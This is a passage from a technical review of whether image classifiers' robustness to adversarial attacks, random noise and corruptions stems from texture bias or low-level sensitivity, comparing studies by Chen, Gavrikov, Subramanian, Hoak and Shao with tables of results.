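Adversarial training, conversely, targets small pixel changes and leads to a preference for shape. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three architectures. Both the training and the attack limited pixel changes to an L2 norm of 3. The table gives percentages except in the last column. The corruption figures are for ImageNet-C copies of photographs whose clean originals both versions of an architecture classified correctly. Filter roughness is the average total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights. For example, a row of three weights, −1, 0 and 1, has a total variation of 2, while a row of three equal weights has 0.

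| Network and training | Shape share | Clean | Under attack | Corrupted | Filter roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary | 26.4 | 56.5 | 0.2 | 35.1 | 110.2 |
| AlexNet, adversarial | 65.3 | 39.8 | 22.3 | 44.9 | 63.6 |
| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 25.1 | 69.8 | 0.1 | 58.3 | 36.5 |
| GoogLeNet, adversarial | 65.6 | 43.6 | 31.2 | 38.8 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 22.2 | 76.1 | 0.4 | 56.9 | 18.4 |
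| ResNet-50, adversarial | 70.4 | 57.9 | 36.1 | 48.8 | 20.0 |

The shape share rose to between 65% and 70% in all three architectures. The networks also became better at using shape when texture was missing. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 4.0% to 22.3% on silhouettes, and it rose from 17.0% to 53.9% on pictures reduced to pure black and white. When the researchers cut photographs into squares and shuffled the pieces, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones.

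Adversarial training made the filters of AlexNet and GoogLeNet much smoother on average, though not those of ResNet-50. Smoother filters should let less pixel noise through, and Chen and colleagues confirmed this by adding mild Gaussian noise to photographs. The noise made the first layer's outputs rougher in the ordinary AlexNet but hardly changed them in the adversarially trained one, even though that network had never trained on such noise.

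The researchers also examined which patterns activate individual units. After adversarial training, many units responded to simple textures and colours instead of objects. Units that detect textures also helped networks classify by shape, so the preference for shape does not come from units that specialise in shape.

Both explanations can account for these results. Suppose neighbouring hairs in a cat's coat differ by 10 brightness levels, and the cat differs from the wall behind it by 75. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can reduce either difference by 16 by brightening the darker side and darkening the brighter one. This reverses the difference between the hairs, from 10 to −6, but only lowers the difference at the cat's outline from 75 to 59. A network trained against this attack therefore has to stop relying on the hairs.

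The network becomes robust because it has switched to shape, according to the texture-bias explanation, whereas the low-level explanation is that small changes now affect its responses less and it also loses faint textures. The shape share rises in both cases, so separating the explanations requires a network that prefers shape without being robust. The networks trained on stylised images meet this condition, because they favoured shape at least as strongly as the adversarially trained networks but remained open to attack.

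### Adversarially trained networks in random noise

Random noise is a second case. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested existing networks on cue-conflict images and on photographs with various distortions. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary training, then for adversarial training with a budget of 4/255. Shape answers are the percentage of all cue-conflict images that a network classified by shape, so they are lower than the shape shares above. The other columns give accuracy, averaged over several strengths of each distortion.

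| Network | Shape answers | Uniform noise | Altered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.6 → 42.3 | 34.2 → 18.8 | 71.9 → 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.4 → 43.1 | 38.0 → 26.3 | 83.6 → 29.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 18.3 → 44.9 | 42.3 → 25.9 | 82.4 → 33.1 |
| XCiT-S12 (transformer) | 25.6 → 46.8 | 55.6 → 40.5 | 98.9 → 47.6 |

Every network gave considerably more shape answers but became less accurate in noise. A general decline in accuracy only partly explains this loss, because ResNet-50's accuracy on colour or grey photographs of the same 16 categories fell by 6 points, from 97.2% to 91.3%, half as much as in noise. Adversarial training with an L2 budget gave nearly the same results. These results are the clearest counterexample to the claim that making a network favour shape makes it robust to random noise.

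The result is also hard to reconcile with the low-level explanation. Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate in Gaussian noise, and Chen and colleagues saw smooth filters block mild noise. The results may differ because of the strength of the noise. Noise that changes each of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph by a random amount of up to 0.1 has an L2 length of about 22, seven times the budget of 3 that Chen and colleagues used in training. A network that responds weakly to changes within its training budget can still respond strongly to much larger ones.

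Contrast may also matter, because noise tests often fade the photograph first to keep the noise from pushing pixels past black or white, and adversarially trained networks do badly on faded pictures. Gavrikov and colleagues offer a broader explanation based on spatial frequency. Adversarial examples have nearly the same mix of frequencies as the photographs they are made from, so training on them doesn't expose a network to the very different mix in noisy or faded images.

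### Forty-eight versions of one network

Interventions involve a few networks at a time. Comparing many networks can show whether robustness generally rises with shape preference, but not whether one causes the other.

Gavrikov's comparison is the best controlled because all 48 models are ResNet-50s trained without extra data. They differ only in how they were trained, so differences in architecture cannot produce a false correlation. He used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. He treated correlations with p ≥ 0.05 as zero.

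Among the models without adversarial training, shape bias correlated only moderately with accuracy on sketches, paintings and similar images, and not significantly with accuracy on corrupted images or under attack. The null result for attacks deserves less weight, because ordinary networks almost always fail under a strong attack and so hardly differ from one another. Their accuracy can vary more on corrupted images, so the null result there is stronger evidence against the texture-bias explanation.

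Among the adversarially trained models, robustness to attack rose with shape bias up to a shape share of about 50% and then fell. These models shared one training recipe and differed only in the type and size of the perturbations. The amount of adversarial training could therefore have driven both shape preference and robustness. The decline above 50% would also be hard to explain if shape preference simply caused robustness.

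Gavrikov found a different pattern for fine detail. Models that could recognise some images from high frequencies alone did better on ordinary and corrupted photographs, but worse under adversarial attack. Even the best model recognised an average of only 9% of images this way. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was a better guide to most other results. Its correlation with average performance on the other benchmarks, excluding stylised images and attacks, was 0.79. He concludes that no single bias explains how well a network generalises.

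He also cites a counterexample from Mummadi and colleagues, who altered training images in a way that increased networks' shape bias but did not make them more robust to common corruptions. This is stronger evidence than a weak correlation because the researchers changed the shape bias themselves.

### Frequency channels in people and networks

A network may be vulnerable because it uses a wider range of spatial frequencies than people do. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured this range in 14 people and 76 networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and adversarially trained models. They converted photographs to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 20% and added noise confined to one of seven frequency bands, each one octave wide (its upper limit was twice its lower one).

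For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy on 16 categories fell to 50%. The observer relies on the bands where a little noise is enough to cause this drop. They fitted a bell curve to the seven thresholds to find the width, centre and peak noise sensitivity of the observer's channel.

The human channel, the band of spatial frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition, was 1.0 octave wide, which is a factor of 2 in frequency. Network channels ranged from 2.3 octaves (a factor of about 5) for a transformer to 5.98 octaves (a factor of about 63) for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise in much of a network's channel therefore harms the network without affecting people.

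Networks with narrower channels favoured shape more, with a correlation of about −0.54 between channel width and shape bias. Width alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. This fits the texture-bias explanation, since networks that favoured shape were sensitive to noise over a smaller range. But the 76 networks differed in architecture, training data and training method, any of which could affect both channel width and shape bias.

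Across all the networks, there was no comparable pattern for adversarial attacks. Within the adversarially trained group, the three channel properties explained 66% of the variance in accuracy under attack, but these networks were all ResNet-50s from the same series that differed in the amount of adversarial training. Unexpectedly, the more robust of these networks had wider channels. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects networks from attack but makes them sensitive to noise in more bands.

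That conclusion may be partly an effect of the test. An adversarially trained network does badly on faded photographs even without noise, so a little noise in almost any band takes its accuracy below 50% and makes its channel look wide. Gavrikov corrected for this by dividing accuracy in noise by accuracy on the faded images alone. He also tested all 1,000 classes on the full validation set. With these changes, the adversarially trained models had some of the narrowest channels, and width correlated negatively with robustness to attack. His closing summary states the opposite relation, so the direction needs an independent check. The centre of the channel no longer correlated with anything.

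### Human-like networks under attack

Shape preference is one of many ways a network can resemble human vision. Hoak and colleagues compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks of neural activity, behaviour and task performance. They then attacked the models with AutoAttack at perturbation budgets of a quarter, a half and one brightness level. They kept the budgets small because most of the models fail completely under stronger attacks, which would make their robustness hard to compare.

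Average similarity to human vision predicted robustness poorly. Similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variance in robustness, and similarity to human behaviour explained at most 7.1%, and only at the smallest budget. Average task performance explained up to 27%.

Some individual benchmarks correlated much more strongly with robustness. Those with the strongest positive correlations included several cue-conflict tests, in which a higher score means more choices by shape. Hoak and colleagues show the individual coefficients only as colours in a heatmap. They describe these benchmarks as measuring selectivity for texture, which can mislead, because the more robust models tended to choose by shape more often on the cue-conflict tests. But robustness also correlated strongly with two benchmarks that measure how closely a model's responses to natural textures match those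 of early visual areas in the brain.

The cue-conflict correlation is the best evidence from a large comparison that texture bias is linked to vulnerability to attacks. But several of the 118 models were adversarially trained, which raises both shape preference and robustness, so these few models could produce much of the correlation. Recalculating it without them would show whether the link holds among ordinarily trained networks, where Gavrikov found none.

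### Changing frequency reliance directly

A very strong correlation can disappear when researchers change the supposed cause. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied ResNet-18s trained to classify photographs from 50 ImageNet classes while also matching brain activity recorded from people. This matching makes a network more robust to adversarial attack, especially when the activity comes from later stages of visual processing.

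The researchers attacked each network and measured how the perturbation's energy was distributed across frequencies, to see which frequencies the network relied on. They then correlated the change in each frequency band with the gain in robustness across ten networks, seven guided by different brain regions and three controls.

| Cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
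| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The 28–56 band is the human channel that Subramanian and colleagues identified. Reliance on it correlates with robustness at 0.98, so it looks like a strong candidate for the cause.

Shao and colleagues tested this by training new networks to rely on chosen bands. An image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. The researchers kept the positions of the waves in the chosen band and randomised the positions of the rest, which destroys the pattern in the other bands without changing their strength. They did this to 30% or 50% of the training images and did not alter the test images.

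The training made the networks rely more on the chosen bands. But networks biased toward the human channel became less robust to attack, and a stronger bias reduced robustness further. Training networks to rely on both the human channel and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness. Training them to rely on low frequencies alone improved robustness modestly at most, even though it changed frequency reliance far more than brain guidance had.

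This experiment gives reason to be cautious about every correlation in this debate, including those between shape bias and robustness. It also counts against a version of the texture-bias explanation that equates shape with low frequencies, since relying much more on low frequencies gave networks little protection. The study did not measure shape bias with cue-conflict images, so it cannot rule out other versions.

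If the low-level explanation meant only that networks rely too much on fine detail, training them on coarse detail should also have helped more. But a network can shift its sensitivity to another frequency band without becoming less sensitive. Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness depends on how a network arranges its responses to different categories, and that frequency reliance is a by-product. They add that changing the training images may be the wrong approach, because the brain's frequency preferences may come from its fixed structure.

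### How the predictions fared

The texture-bias explanation correctly predicted that training on stylised or blurred images would make networks more robust to random noise. It failed for adversarial training, where four networks gave more shape answers but did worse in noise. Training that favours shape is therefore not enough to make a network robust to random noise, and the gains from stylised and blurred images may depend on some other property of those images.

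Low-level sensitivity explains the gains from blur and fixed filters, but it too does not easily explain the results for adversarially trained networks in strong noise. It is also hard to reconcile with two findings about accurate networks. Tomasini and colleagues found that they have higher noise sensitivity (G), whereas Gavrikov found that accurate ImageNet models generally do better on corrupted images. Both results can be true, since a better network also starts from higher accuracy on clean images, but they show that G alone cannot predict how many mistakes a network will make.

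Neither explanation predicted the results for natural corruptions well. Shape preference didn't determine which corruptions a network could handle, as the contrasting results for snow and defocus show. It also didn't correlate with overall robustness among ordinarily trained ResNet-50s. Low-level sensitivity may explain why compression and pixelation cause errors, but it doesn't explain errors on low-contrast images, which contain no small added changes for a network to overreact to.

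The evidence for the low-level explanation is strongest for adversarial attacks. Shape training without adversarial examples left networks vulnerable, while training directly against small changes raised accuracy under attack from below 1% to between 22% and 36%. The explanation is partly true almost by definition, since an attack works only if a small change to the image alters the network's response enough to change the predicted class. The informative finding is that a network's preference can move most of the way from texture to shape while the network remains sensitive to small changes.

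No study covered here measured both shape share and G in the same networks and then counted their errors in noise. Gavrikov has published all 48 of his models, so researchers could do this without training new models. If G predicted the errors among models with the same shape share and clean accuracy, that would favour low-level sensitivity as the explanation. If shape share predicted the errors among models with the same G, texture bias would have an effect of its own.
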